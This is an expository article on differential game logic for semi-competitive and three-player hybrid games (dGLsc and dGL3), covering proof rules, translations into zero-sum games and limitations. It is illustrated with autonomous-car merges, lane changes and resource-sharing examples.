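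A lane change shows how the two sets can differ. Car A wants to move into the lane in front of car B, and g is the gap in metres. In each round, B either keeps the gap the same or slows down to widen it by a metre. A decides when to stop waiting.

`((g:=g ∪ g:=g+1)ᵈ)*`

A needs a gap of at least 10 m, and B is willing to leave up to 30 m. If they compete, A wins only when the gap is already at least 10 m, because B can refuse to widen it. If they cooperate, the calculation starts with gaps of 10 to 30 m, which satisfy both goals, and works backward. The first step adds gaps down to 9 m, the second adds gaps down to 8 m, and so on until the set contains every gap up to 30 m. From 4 m, B has to ease off in six rounds to reach 10 m.

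A therefore wins from every starting gap, though below 10 m it needs B's help. Above 30 m, B has already lost because the gap never shrinks, and A wins by stopping at once. B wins from every gap up to 30 m because it can keep the gap unchanged for as long as A waits.

### Tomato juice for orange juice

Butte and Platzer demonstrate the logic with two planes that are still on the ground. Angel's plane is missing 3 litres of orange juice and Demon's is missing 5 litres of tomato juice. Each player has plenty of what the other needs. More than the missing amount would overflow the tank, and less would leave some passengers thirsty. With o and t for the litres delivered, the claim is:

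`o=0 ∧ t=0 → ⟨{t′=1}; {o′=1}ᵈ⟩(o=3, t=5)`

Angel pours tomato juice into Demon's tank for as long as it likes. Demon then pours orange juice into Angel's tank for as long as it likes. Neither player controls the variable in its own goal.

The calculation starts with Demon's pouring. Angel wins this step if every amount Demon could pour gives o=3, which is impossible, or if some amount gives o=3 while t=5. The second condition holds exactly when o ≤ 3 and t=5. Demon wins from every state with t=5, because pouring orange juice does not change t.

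These two regions become the goals for Angel's pouring. Angel can now win if pouring for some duration leads to o ≤ 3 and t = 5. This is possible from any state with o ≤ 3 and t ≤ 5, including the starting state o = t = 0, so the formula is true. The same calculation for Demon shows that it wins too.

Angel's goal after the first step involves tomato juice, although its stated goal does not. If Angel stopped pouring at 4 litres, Demon would have lost, and Angel could no longer rely on getting any orange juice. Under dGL, Angel could not win from any state, since Demon could always pour the wrong amount.

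The example relies on the tie-break rule that a player helps the other when both can win. Once Demon has its 5 litres, it has won no matter what it pours, and it stops at exactly 3 only because of this rule. The example also assumes that the players can pour exactly 3 litres, which no real pump can do. A practical model would give each player a range, such as 2.9 to 3 litres, and the calculation would work in the same way.

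### Who goes first at the merge

In the merge game, A's goal X is again a=1 ∧ b=0 (A goes and B yields), which A could not achieve from any state under dGL.

Suppose B's goal is only to avoid a crash:

`⟨merge⟩(a=1 ∧ b=0, ¬(a=1 ∧ b=1))`

B moves last. Before B's move, A wins if both of B's options end in X, or if one of them ends in X ∩ Y. If A has gone (a=1), B can satisfy both goals by yielding (`b:=0`). If A has yielded, neither of B's options satisfies A's goal. A's winning region before B's move is therefore a=1, and B's is the set of all states, because B can always yield. A moves first and can set a to 1 from any state, so A wins from every state, as does B.

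This result assumes less goodwill than the juice example does. Once A has gone, B can avoid a crash only by yielding, so it brakes in its own interest. The proof uses only the rule that a player never loses on purpose.

Now suppose B also wants to go first. Its goal becomes "no crash and b=1", which means a=0 ∧ b=1, so no state satisfies both players' goals. If A goes, B can no longer reach its goal, so A cannot rely on B to brake. A's winning region is therefore empty, as in dGL. B's is empty too, because B needs A to yield and A gains nothing by yielding. Both regions can be empty in dGLsc, whereas in dGL one player would always have a winning strategy.

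| B's goal | What B does once A has gone | A can go first | B can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | has won already, so it yields to help A | yes | yes |
| b=0 | yields for its own sake | yes | yes |
| no crash | yields for its own sake | yes | yes |
| no crash and b=1 | has lost, so it may do anything | no | no |
| the opposite of A's goal | goes, to stop A from winning | no | yes |

Every row uses the same game and differs only in the formula for B's goal, which the person who writes the model chooses.

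The choice could lead two designers to correct proofs of incompatible conclusions. A's designer may assume that B only wants to avoid a crash, and prove that A can go first. B's designer may assume the same about A and prove `[merge](¬(a=1 ∧ b=1), a=0 ∧ b=1)`, which says that B can go first and is also true in every state. If A went, B could no longer reach its goal and might go too, so an A that only wants to avoid a crash yields in its own interest.

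Butte and Platzer present dGLsc as a solution to the danger of each player expecting the other to avoid the accident. It solves this problem when a single formula contains both players' actual goals. With the true goals, a=1 ∧ b=0 for A and a=0 ∧ b=1 for B, neither designer could prove that their car goes first. The danger returns if each designer has to guess the other car's goal and assumes the other car wants less than it does.

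### Why the logic assumes help at all

Butte and Platzer explain that the tie-break is needed for monotonicity, the property that larger goals never make a winning region smaller. Monotonicity would fail under the seemingly safer assumption that B just pursues its own goal, picking freely among the options that achieve it.

In the merge example, suppose first that B's goal is b=0. B must yield to meet it, so A can go first from every state. Now weaken B's goal to "true", which every outcome satisfies. Without the tie-break, B is indifferent between yielding and going, so A can no longer rely on it to yield. A's winning region shrinks from all states to none, even though A's goal hasn't changed and B's has only become easier to meet.

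With the tie-break, B yields in both cases. Butte and Platzer prove that this holds in general: if X ⊆ X₂ and Y ⊆ Y₂, then

`Ang(α, X, Y) ⊆ Ang(α, X₂, Y₂)` and `Dem(α, X, Y) ⊆ Dem(α, X₂, Y₂)`

The paper also proves a second version: if the goals do not overlap at first, enlarging Angel's goal never shrinks Angel's region, however Demon's goal changes, and the same holds for Demon. This covers players with opposite goals, where enlarging one goal shrinks the other and the first version does not apply.

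Monotonicity makes the logic behave as one would expect. It also guarantees that the smallest and largest sets in the definition of repetition exist. These sets are fixed points, which means that another round would not change them.

None of this is evidence that real agents break ties in each other's favour. Helping A may put B at a disadvantage even when it doesn't affect B's goal. In the merge, B has to brake to a complete stop to yield, when it could have gone through at full speed. If B's goal is "true", B makes this stop purely for A's benefit under the logic's tie-break. A designer who doubts that a real agent would do this can look for proofs that don't need the tie-break. The merge has such a proof when B's goal is "no crash", because B then brakes to protect itself.

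### Safety first, progress second

Most drivers at a merge would like to go first, but would rather go second than crash. Their preferences have at least three levels, with going first at the top, not going first in the middle and crashing at the bottom. A yes-or-no goal can only separate these outcomes into two groups. If B's goal is "no crash", B does not care about going first. If it is "no crash and b=1", B considers a crash no worse than going second.

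A cannot go first in the table because of the second version. The logic allows B to crash into A because B has already lost, though an actual driver would still have much to lose. The same empty threat made dGL's result for the merge so conservative. dGLsc removes the threat only if the formula for B's goal counts yielding as a win.

A modeller can sometimes work around the problem by giving B the goal `(a=0 ∧ b=1) ∨ (a=1 ∧ b=0)`, which means that B goes if A has yielded and yields if A has gone. B then behaves like the ordinary driver in every case, and A can go first. But to write this goal, the modeller has to work out the best result that B can still achieve after each of A's moves. This is easy with two moves, but in a long encounter with continuous motion, it would mean solving much of the game before stating the formula. Butte's three-player logic also gives each player a single yes-or-no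 goal, so it has the same limitation.

Other researchers build the ranking into the game. In *games of ordered preference*, each player ranks its objectives and never sacrifices a more important one for less important ones. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (de las Heras Molins, Roy-Almonacid and colleagues, 2025) defines how a player chooses between two trajectories. The player finds the most important objective on which they differ and picks the trajectory that does better on it. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

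Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, apply the idea to an ambulance coming up behind a passenger car. The ambulance ranks reaching its destination above obeying the speed limit, and the car ranks them the other way. Avoiding a collision is a hard constraint for both. In the computed solution, the ambulance slows down to avoid hitting the car, and the car briefly exceeds the speed limit to avoid being hit. Each vehicle gives up something it values to stay safe. A car with the single goal "no crash and within the speed limit" would have no reason to do this once it had to break the limit, because it would already have failed that goal.

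A more common approach combines all objectives into a single weighted score. Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil object that suitable weights are hard to find and the resulting optimisation problem can become numerically unstable. With a weighted score, a large enough reduction in travel time could also outweigh a small violation of a safety margin.

Ranked objectives make the calculations harder. Lee, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Exponential Complexity in Games of Ordered Preference*, show that under the earlier method, the number of variables for each player grows exponentially with the number of levels in its ranking. With their new method, the number grows only polynomially. For problems with quadratic objectives and linear constraints, the new method finds the same solutions. For other problems, it may also return points that are not solutions, so the paper includes a test that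 can certify that a point is a solution. These methods compute plans numerically from a given starting state, whereas dGLsc proves that a player can win from a whole region of states.

Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, describe a simpler hierarchy from earlier work on urban driving, where avoiding collisions takes strict priority over each driver's individual costs, just as in "safety first, progress second". They also allow rankings that leave some rules unordered. In one of their examples, two robots meet in a narrow corridor and must not collide. Each should also keep its distance from the other and stay inside a marked area, but neither of those two rules has priority. A robot that leaves the area to keep its distance has therefore done neither better nor worse than one that stays inside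 and passes too close.

Work closer to formal verification can also rank goals. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) studies games with random events, where a player has an ordered list of goals such as "reach one of these states" or "never enter those". Each goal only breaks ties between strategies that do equally well on all the goals above it. The other player tries to minimise what the first player maximises, so these games can express "safety first, progress second" only against an opponent. dGLsc allows shared goals but cannot rank them.

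## Proof rules and what a proved formula guarantees

A winning region usually contains infinitely many states, so nobody can check a claim about it one state at a time. A proof calculus instead works with formulas, using rules that replace a claim about a game with claims about its parts until only arithmetic on real numbers remains.

### An axiom for each player

For every kind of game, the calculus of Butte and Platzer has one axiom for Angel and one for Demon. Each axiom restates a winning region as a formula, with "or" in place of a union and "and" in place of an intersection. The axioms for a choice are:

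- `⟨α ∪ β⟩(P, Q) ↔ ⟨α⟩(P, Q) ∨ ⟨β⟩(P, Q)`
- `[α ∪ β](P, Q) ↔ ([α](P, Q) ∧ [β](P, Q)) ∨ ([α](P, Q) ∧ ⟨α⟩(P, Q)) ∨ ([β](P, Q) ∧ ⟨β⟩(P, Q))`

dGL needs only Angel's axioms, since determinacy turns any claim about Demon into the denial of a claim about Angel. In dGLsc, this works only when the goals are exact opposites. A prover could also use the dual to turn `[α](P, Q)` into `⟨αᵈ⟩(Q, P)`, which is a claim about Angel. But the only axiom that applies to a dual game turns the formula straight back, so Demon needs axioms of its own.

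The merge shows how the axioms work. Let P be A's goal, `a=1 ∧ b=0`, and let Q be B's goal, "no crash". Proving `⟨merge⟩(P, Q)` takes five steps:

1. By the axiom for sequences, A's first move must reach a state where `⟨(b:=0 ∪ b:=1)ᵈ⟩(P, Q)` is true.
2. The axiom for duals swaps the goals and gives `[b:=0 ∪ b:=1](Q, P)`.
3. Demon's axiom for choice splits this into three cases: P holds for both values of b, or P and Q both hold for b=0, or P and Q both hold for b=1.
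4. The axioms for assignment substitute the values. P becomes `a=1` for b=0 and false for b=1, and Q is true for b=0. Only the middle case can hold, and it reduces to `a=1`.
5. Angel's axiom for choice turns A's move into `0=1 ∨ 1=1`, which is true.

For continuous motion, the axioms replace the differential equation with its solution, and "some duration" and "every duration" become quantifiers over t ≥ 0.

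Butte and Platzer prove that the calculus is sound, meaning that every formula provable in it is true in all states. For each axiom, they show that both sides describe the same set of states. Whether a formula is true depends on the definitions of the winning regions, which already include the tie-break, so soundness gives no reason to believe that a real car will break ties this way.

### Two invariants for a loop

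An axiom for repetition lets the prover unroll a loop by one round:

`⟨α*⟩(P, Q) ↔ P ∨ ⟨α; α*⟩(P, Q)`

This is enough when a few rounds suffice. In the lane change, B can widen a 4 m gap to 10 m in six rounds, so six unrollings prove that A wins. Unrolling cannot show that A loses, because A might always win in some later round. For this, the calculus has a fixpoint rule with two invariants, R₁ and R₂. The prover has to show:

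- `P ∨ ⟨α⟩R₁ → R₁`
- `(P ∧ Q) ∨ (⟨α⟩(R₂, R₂) ∧ [α](R₂, R₂)) → R₂`

and may then conclude `⟨α*⟩(P, Q) → R₁ ∨ R₂`. A formula with one goal, such as `⟨α⟩R₁`, has its zero-sum meaning from dGL. The talk slides by Butte and Platzer place the rule beside the definition of Angel's winning region. R₁ covers the states from which Angel wins by competing, and R₂ covers those from which it wins by cooperating.

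Suppose A now wants a gap of 10 to 20 m, while B is still willing to leave up to 30 m. Let R₁ be "10 to 20 m". An opponent can always leave the gap as it is, so A cannot force the gap into this range from outside. Let R₂ be "at most 20 m". Gaps never shrink, so the two cars cannot reduce a larger gap to 20 m even if they cooperate. Both conditions hold, so the rule proves that A can win only from gaps of up to 20 m. The two invariants differ because A can achieve less alone than with B's help.

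A simpler induction rule for Demon follows from the fixpoint rule. If `Q → [α]Q` holds, meaning that Demon can keep Q true for one round against an opponent, then `Q → [α*](P, Q)` holds for any number of rounds and any goal P. In the lane change, this rule proves that B wins from every gap of up to 30 m, whatever A wants.

### Two goals reduced to one

The most informative result about dGLsc is a translation into zero-sum games:

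- `⟨α⟩(P, Q) ↔ ⟨α⁻ᵈ⟩(P ∧ Q) ∨ ⟨α⟩P`
- `[α](P, Q) ↔ ⟨α⁻ᵈ⟩(P ∧ Q) ∨ [α]Q`

The game α⁻ᵈ is α with every dual operator deleted, so one player makes all the choices. Butte describes the same effect in terms of coalitions, where a hybrid game reduces to a hybrid system if both players join forces. Angel therefore wins α in dGLsc if it can beat an opponent, or if one controller making all the choices could meet both goals.

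The derivation rests on one observation:

`⟨α⟩P ∧ [α]Q → ⟨α⁻ᵈ⟩(P ∧ Q)`

Suppose Angel can force P and Demon can force Q. If both follow their strategies, the play ends with P and Q both true, and a single controller could have made the same moves.

Butte and Platzer then prove both equivalences together, by induction on the structure of the game. They assume the equivalences for the parts of a game and derive them for the whole. Take Demon's axiom for `α ∪ β`, and write C(α) for `⟨α⁻ᵈ⟩(P ∧ Q)`. By assumption, Demon wins α if C(α) or [α]Q holds, and Angel wins α if C(α) or ⟨α⟩P holds. Both can therefore win α if C(α) holds or if `[α]Q ∧ ⟨α⟩P` holds. By the observation, the second condition implies C(α), so only C(α) is left. The same argument works for β. The one remaining way for Demon to win is to beat an opponent in both games, and altogether this gives:

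`C(α) ∨ C(β) ∨ ([α]Q ∧ [β]Q)`

In the equivalence for `α ∪ β`, either a single controller could meet both goals, or Demon can beat an opponent whichever game Angel picks.

Sequences need more care because Angel may be able to force α to end in a state from which it wins β, without controlling whether it will then need Demon's help. If Angel cannot ensure that it wins β alone, determinacy gives Demon a strategy in α for avoiding the states from which Angel could do so. When both follow their strategies, α ends in a state where cooperation meets both goals, so one controller could have met both from the start. Duals are easy because swapping the goals does not change `P ∧ Q`.

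For loops, the published proof of the observation contains a slip. It bounds a greatest fixed point from above by a least one, although the least is never larger. The observation is still true, and a different argument proves it. Let W be the set of states from which Demon can keep Q true for any number of rounds, and let C be the set from which one controller could reach `P ∧ Q`. Consider the set Z of states that are in C or outside W:

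- Z contains every state where P holds, because Q also holds throughout W, which puts any such state in W into C.
- Angel cannot force its way into Z from outside. If it could do so from a state in W, Demon could at the same time force the round to end in W. By the observation for a single round, one controller could then reach C, so the starting state was already in C.

Angel's zero-sum winning region is the smallest set with these two properties, so it lies inside Z. Any state in both this region and W must therefore be in C.

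### Completeness, and why the other rules stay

Butte and Platzer prove that adding the equivalences to the calculus as axioms would not make any new formula provable. They compare this result to Gentzen's cut elimination, a theorem showing that a convenient proof rule is unnecessary.

Relative completeness then follows quickly from the equivalences, which turn any dGLsc formula into one where the players' goals are exact opposites. For opposite goals, the rules of dGLsc match those of dGL, which Platzer had already proved relatively complete. One weakness is that the proof uses auxiliary rules whose derivations Butte and Platzer leave to the reader.

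If every formula has a translation into dGL, a designer could write the translation by hand and use existing dGL tools. Butte and Platzer give three reasons for keeping their own rules:

- The translation produces two games to analyse, joined by "or". A prover often cannot discard either one, because each may be winnable only from some of the states.
- The dGLsc rules take a game apart piece by piece, so a proof about one piece is reusable elsewhere. The translation rewrites the whole game at once.
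- A formula with a goal for each player is easier to write and read.

The paper's evidence for the saved work is a single small proof, the juice example, which splits into competition and cooperation only in the second-to-last step. For the merge, however, the translation gives a shorter proof than the five steps above, because one controller sets a=1 and b=0, which meets both goals.

The translation also shows a designer whether a guarantee depends on B. If `⟨α⟩P` is true, A can achieve `P` without B's help. If only `⟨α⁻ᵈ⟩(P ∧ Q)` is true, A needs B's help.

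### One good run

The examples in the rest of this section do not come from the paper, but they follow from its published definitions.

In the cooperative case, `⟨α⁻ᵈ⟩(P ∧ Q)` requires only that at least one run ends with both `P` and `Q` true. This guarantee is weak, since any merge is safe if both controllers happen to choose well. To rely on it, the designer has to assume that the players will find such a run.

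Suppose two cars, A and B, are driving toward each other on a narrow road, and each must swerve. Let m = 1 if A swerves to its own right and m = 0 if it swerves to its own left, and define n the same way for B. The cars pass safely if m = n.

`(m:=0 ∪ m:=1); (n:=0 ∪ n:=1)ᵈ`

If both players have the goal m = n, both win in dGLsc because B sees which side A picks and picks the matching one. But real drivers may swerve at the same moment. If each picks a side by an independent coin toss, they crash half the time, even though a correct proof shows that both win.

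The formula is still true if B moves first, so changing the order of moves does not reveal the problem. Deleting the duals also deletes the information about who makes which choice. In dGL, by contrast, if A has to move first against an opponent that sees its choice, A cannot guarantee a match, and the formula `⟨α⟩(m=n)` is false. dGL modellers who do not know what the other car will see can therefore take the precaution of letting the protected car commit first and assuming that the other car sees everything. A strategy that works under this assumption also works against a car that sees less, because extra information can only help an opponent do harm. In dGLsc, the same modelling choice is optimistic, because extra information helps B to help A.

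According to Platzer, the logic cannot simply drop the assumption that players see each other's moves, because formulas would then have to specify what each choice may depend on. That requires Henkin quantifiers, which ordinary first-order logic does not have.

Seeing every move is not enough to guarantee the proved outcome in a loop. In the original lane change, A needs a gap of at least 10 m, B accepts up to 30 m, and the current gap is 4 m. If B leaves the gap unchanged for a round, both players can still win because B could widen it later, so B has followed the semi-competitive rule. B can do the same in every later round. A eventually has to stop waiting and loses, although A should win according to the formula. The definition of the winning region guarantees that a finite good run exists, but the semi-competitive rule doesn't require B to make progress along it. A deadline solves this.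 If exactly six rounds remain, B has to widen the gap in every one of them, because skipping one would make it impossible for A to win.

### Self-interest or goodwill

The cooperative case also does not distinguish help that B gives to save itself, such as braking at the merge, from help that depends on the tie-break, such as exact pouring in the juice example.

For a game in which A moves first and B responds, a dGL formula can tell them apart:

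`⟨A's move⟩([B's move]Q ∧ ⟨B's move⟩(Q → P))`

The formula is true if A has a move after which B can still reach its own goal Q, and every outcome that meets Q also meets A's goal P. A then wins as long as B does not lose on purpose. Both modalities inside the brackets are zero-sum, so the proof never uses the tie-break.

The formula is true for the merge when B's goal is "no crash". It is also true for the head-on meeting, provided B sees A's choice, because both players want the same outcome. It is false for the juice example because most amounts Demon could pour meet Demon's goal but not Angel's.

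### Stopping the clock

Two cars are 20 m apart and approach each other head-on at a combined 10 m/s, with no braking or steering. Let d be the gap between them, which becomes negative once they have passed through each other. Safety requires them to be at least 2 m apart, or d² ≥ 4. With Angel in control of how long the motion lasts, consider:

`d=20 → [d′=−10](d²≥4, d²≥4)`

After t seconds, the gap is 20 − 10t, so the cars collide at t = 2. The zero-sum version, `[d′=−10]d²≥4`, is false from d = 20 because Angel can stop the clock during the collision. The dGLsc version is true because Demon wins if some duration satisfies both goals, and a duration of zero does. Angel stops the clock immediately, while the cars are still 20 m apart.

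A modeller used to dGL can easily write this formula. In dGL, the opponent usually controls time, as WALL·E did in the game with EVE. Platzer warns that some games become trivial if the player who wants to be safe controls time, since that player can reach a safe state and then keep choosing durations of zero. The same problem arises in dGLsc when a friendly player controls time.

The goals of a game apply only when play ends, so they cannot require safety throughout the motion. The repair has two parts. Put safety into the evolution domain, which must hold for the whole motion, and add a clock t that starts at 0 and has to reach 3 seconds:

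`d=20 ∧ t=0 → [{d′=−10, t′=1 & d²≥4}](t=3, t=3)`

Neither part is enough alone:

| Safety in the evolution domain | Goals require t = 3 | Formula | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | true | Angel stops at 0 s |
| no | yes | true | the cars pass through each other and are 10 m apart at 3 s |
| yes | no | true | Angel stops at 0 s |
| yes | yes | false | the gap falls to 2 m at 1.8 s, so no run reaches 3 s |

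In the rows without safety in the evolution domain, both goals still include d² ≥ 4.

The repaired formula can also be true when it should be. Suppose the cars brake so that their closing speed v, initially 10 m/s, falls by 3 m/s every second:

`d=20 ∧ v=10 ∧ t=0 → [{d′=−v, v′=−3, t′=1 & d²≥4}](t=3, t=3)`

After 3 seconds, they are 3.5 m apart and still closing at 1 m/s. The gap has been shrinking the whole time, so it was never smaller than 3.5 m, and the formula is true.

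The time requirement has to be part of the goals. If the modeller instead adds the test `?t=3` after the motion in the version without braking, Angel cannot pass the test because the evolution domain stops the motion at 1.8 s. Demon then wins by default, and the formula is true even though the two cars are on course to collide.

The printed dGLsc axioms for continuous motion cover only differential equations without evolution domains. dGL's proof rules have the same restriction, but in dGL an extra game can replace any evolution domain. Angel drives forward, and Demon then runs a copy of the motion backwards to look for a moment when the domain was violated. This works because an opponent will look for a violation, which a friendly Demon will not do. In the version without braking, Angel could drive for 3 seconds, straight through the collision, and Demon could choose to rewind by zero seconds.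 Demon would then check only the final state, where the cars are 10 m apart, and the false formula would become true.

A modeller can avoid the error by first applying the translation, which splits the formula into two zero-sum claims, and Platzer's replacement is valid in each. A more direct solution is to extend the dGLsc axioms so that the evolution domain must hold at every moment up to the chosen duration.

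After the repair, one player still controls the clock. Butte's three-player logic can give the clock to a third player, and two cars that form a coalition without that player must then be safe whenever the third player stops the clock.

### Who acts last

Butte and Platzer claim that dGLsc prevents accidents in which each agent waits for the other to act. This claim depends on strict turn-taking and on knowing the agents' true goals. When players take turns, one always moves last and cannot rely on anyone to act afterward. At the merge, A relies on B to brake, but B does not rely on A.

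The protection disappears when the agents move simultaneously, even if both designers know the true goals. Suppose each car's only goal is to avoid a crash. If one car moves first, it may go, because the other can still yield. If both decide at the same instant, both may go by following this same strategy, and they crash. If each tosses its own coin to choose between going and yielding, they crash a quarter of the time.

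Two decisions can be effectively simultaneous even if they happen at different times. B decides one second after A, but if B's sensors and software need more than a second to recognise what A is doing, B decides without knowing A's choice. The safety of A's strategy therefore depends on B's reaction time, which the merge game does not include.

The order of moves at the merge also depends partly on the model. Both cars start at the same distance and speed, so both have their last chance to brake at 3 seconds. A moves first only because the model makes it decide at 2 seconds and never reconsider. If A's real controller can still reconsider, both cars reach their last chance together, and each may expect the other to brake. A's proof applies only if A actually commits to going at 2 seconds and B can see that it has. By committing, A gives up its last chance to brake and depends entirely on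 B.

A can avoid that risk by yielding, which prevents a crash even if the cars move simultaneously. But `⟨merge⟩(P, Q)` with "no crash" as both goals is true whether A plans to yield or to go, so a designer cannot tell from the formula alone which strategy depends on B.

Butte and Platzer acknowledge that misunderstandings can cause crashes even between players who are willing to cooperate. As future work, they suggest studying players who sometimes fail to cooperate and would have to actively agree to do so. At the merge, the cars would have to agree on which one brakes, and both would need to know within 3 seconds that they had agreed.

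## Three agents and coalitions

Suppose a third car, C, follows B towards the merge, so closely that it will hit B if B brakes and C does not. A still wants to go first while B yields. If A goes, B can avoid A only by braking, and braking is safe only if C brakes too. Cooperation between A and B was enough with two cars, but now A also depends on C, which it may never interact with directly.

A two-player logic can describe this only by merging two of the cars into one player, and merging B and C assumes that they coordinate. The tie-break of dGLsc doesn't extend to three players either. A player that wins whatever it does should help the other player, but if two others need different things, the rule doesn't determine which one to help.

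In Butte's three-player logic, dGL3, a formula specifies which coalitions it is about, and players do not help each other automatically. A coalition is a set of players that act as one to meet all of its members' goals.

### A number on every decision

dGL uses the dual operator to pass control to the other player. With three players, "the other player" is ambiguous, so dGL3 drops the dual and labels every decision with the number of the player who makes it. In `α ∪₂ β`, player 2 chooses between α and β. In `{x′ = f(x) & Q}₃`, player 3 decides how long the motion lasts. Player 1 has to pass the test `?₁Q`, and player 2 decides when to stop repeating `α*₂`. Assignments and sequences have no label because nobody decides anything in them.

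With A, B and C as players 1, 2 and 3, the merge becomes:

`(a:=0 ∪₁ a:=1); (b:=0 ∪₂ b:=1); (c:=0 ∪₃ c:=1)`

As before, 0 means that a car brakes and 1 means that it keeps going.

A winning region in dGL3 is the set of pairs of a state and a coalition where the coalition can win from that state. None of the rules changes the coalition, so we can read them for one coalition at a time. In the table, X is the set of states that meet the coalition's goal, and Win(α, X) is the set of states from which the coalition can win α.

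| Game | Coalition includes player i | Coalition does not include player i |
|---|---|---|
| `?ᵢQ` | states in X where Q holds | states in X, and all states where Q is false |
| `α ∪ᵢ β` | Win(α, X) ∪ Win(β, X) | Win(α, X) ∩ Win(β, X) |
| `{x′ = f(x) & Q}ᵢ` | states from which some possible duration ends in X | states from which every possible duration ends in X |
| `α*ᵢ` | the smallest Z such that X ∪ Win(α, Z) ⊆ Z | the largest Z such that Z ⊆ X ∩ Win(α, Z) |

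A coalition can rely on its own members to choose well, but it must be ready for anything an outsider could do. The middle column therefore matches Angel's rules in dGL, and the right-hand column matches Demon's. For repetition, the prose in Butte's paper swaps "smallest" and "largest", but the displayed definition and the proofs match the table.

### Goals for coalitions

Each player has its own goal, and the goal constructor `Ξ(P₁, P₂, P₃)` combines the goals of a coalition's members. For the coalition {1, 2} it means `P₁ ∧ P₂`, and for player 1 alone it means `P₁`. A larger coalition controls more decisions but has to meet more goals, so adding a member can turn a winning coalition into a losing one.

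Because `Ξ` has a different meaning for each coalition, it is neither true nor false of a state alone. dGL3 calls such formulas game formulas, and they are true or false of a state and a coalition together. The game formula `⟨[α]⟩(π)` means that the coalition can play α in such a way that π holds for it at the end. To turn this into a claim about a state, the modeller specifies a set K of coalitions and uses one of two modalities:

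- `◇K: π` means that at least one coalition in K satisfies π.
- `□K: π` means that every coalition in K satisfies π.

If K contains only one coalition, the two mean the same. In dGL, by contrast, `⟨α⟩` and `[α]` distinguish between Angel's strategies and Demon's.

At the merge, A's goal is `a=1 ∧ b=0`, B's goal is to avoid both collisions, and C's goal is not to hit B. The coalition of A and B loses, because C might not brake. All three cars together win by choosing a=1, b=0 and c=0.

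### Five litres for two drivers

Butte's own example takes place at a filling station. Two drivers, players 1 and 3, each need exactly 5 litres. The attendant, player 2, picks one of the two tanks and decides how long to fill it. The attendant's goal is "true", so any outcome will do. Let x and y be the litres in the two tanks, and let K₁ be the set of all coalitions that include player 1. The claim is:

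`x=0 ∧ y=0 → ◇K₁: ⟨[{x′=1}₂ ∪₂ {y′=1}₂]⟩(Ξ(x=5, true, y=5))`

It means that driver 1 belongs to at least one coalition that can win. The definitions give this result for each coalition:

| Coalition | Has to achieve | Wins | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| driver 1 | x=5 | no | the attendant may pour any amount into either tank |
| driver 3 | y=5 | no | the same |
| attendant | true | yes | every outcome counts |
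| both drivers | x=5 and y=5 | no | neither controls the pump |
| driver 1 and attendant | x=5 | yes | fill the first tank for 5 units of time |
| driver 3 and attendant | y=5 | yes | fill the second tank for 5 units of time |
| all three | x=5 and y=5 | no | the attendant fills only one tank |

The claim is true because driver 1 and the attendant can win together. The matching claim for driver 3 is also true, but no run of the game gives both drivers their fuel.

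In dGL3, two designers can each correctly prove that their own agent can win, even though only one agent can succeed. This could happen on a road if two cars want to merge and a truck can make room for only one of them. It cannot happen in dGLsc, because if both players can win from the same state, the translation into zero-sum games guarantees a run that meets both goals.

The conflict disappears if the attendant serves twice, which the modeller can express by playing the game two times in a row. All three players then win together, because the attendant can fill one tank after the other.

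### Stating the help instead of assuming it

Without driver 3, driver 1 can win in dGLsc even though the formula doesn't mention an agreement. The attendant has already won, so the tie-break rule makes it help driver 1 by pouring exactly 5 litres. Butte and Platzer built this help into the meaning of every dGLsc formula. In dGL3, driver 1 wins only with the attendant's help, so the formula has to specify their partnership.

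The two logics fit together closely. Let player 1 make Angel's decisions and player 2 make Demon's, while player 3 decides nothing. The dGLsc formula `⟨α⟩(P, Q)` is then equivalent to:

`◇{{1}, {1, 2}}: ⟨[α]⟩(Ξ(P, Q, true))`

This follows from the translation of dGLsc into zero-sum games. The coalition {1} corresponds to the competitive case and {1, 2} to the cooperative case. A dGLsc formula always allows both, but in dGL3 a designer who doesn't want to rely on B can leave out {1, 2}.

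dGL3 also needs no tie-break for monotonicity. An outsider's goal has no effect on the coalition's winning region, and weakening a member's goal can only make the region larger.

However, because dGL3 ignores outsiders' goals, a coalition cannot rely on their self-interest. Once B brakes at the merge, C can reach its own goal only by braking too. A and B cannot assume it will, because dGL3 allows an outsider to do anything, including crashing its own car. To make use of C's self-interest, the designer has to add C to the coalition. This assumes much more than self-interest, because members of a coalition pursue all their goals jointly, even when a member gains nothing by it.

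### Reducing a coalition to two players

For any one coalition, dGL3 reduces to dGL. Every decision that belongs to a member goes to Angel, and every other decision goes to Demon. Angel's goal is the conjunction of the members' goals. For players 1 and 2, this gives:

`◇{{1, 2}}: ⟨[α]⟩(Ξ(P₁, P₂, P₃)) ↔ ⟨α⁻{1,2}⟩(P₁ ∧ P₂)`

Here `α⁻{1,2}` is the two-player version of α. For several coalitions, a diamond formula becomes several such claims joined by "or", and a box formula becomes several joined by "and".

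Butte also translates in the other direction, from dGL to dGL3. Players 1 and 2 replace Angel and share the goal P, while player 3 replaces Demon and has the goal "not P". Player 1 makes all of Angel's decisions, and player 2 makes none. Butte proves that a formula is provable in dGL exactly when its translation is provable in dGL3, and that the same holds for translations from dGL3 to dGL. dGL3 therefore inherits dGL's relative completeness, and anything provable in dGL3 can also be proved in dGL with enough modelling effort.

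The practical advantage is that one proof can cover several coalitions at once. To prove the claim about driver 1, Butte splits the four coalitions in K₁ only once, into those with the attendant and those without. For the coalitions with the attendant, the axioms reduce the claim to whether some t ≥ 0 satisfies t = 5.

This saving depends on the attendant making every decision. The axioms for a decision by player i apply to a set of coalitions only if all of them include player i or all exclude it. If players 2 and 3 both make decisions, a proof about K₁ may have to split the set twice, which leaves each coalition in a separate set. Butte suggests extending the logic to any number of players. However, each new player roughly doubles the number of possible coalitions, and ten players could form 1,023. Nobody has yet built dGL3 into a theorem prover.

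One of the rules for handling several coalitions at once is also wrong as printed. For motion that an outsider controls, it replaces "the same coalition wins for every duration" with "for every duration, some coalition wins". Suppose player 3 controls a clock t that starts at 0. Player 1 wants t ≤ 1 when the clock stops, and player 2 wants t > 1. Neither can guarantee a win alone, because player 3 can stop the clock at a time that suits the other. But one of the two goals holds at any moment, so the rule would prove that one of these players can guarantee a win alone. The basic axiom covers only one coalition and is correct, so a prover can avoid the error by splitting the set of coalitions before applying the axiom.

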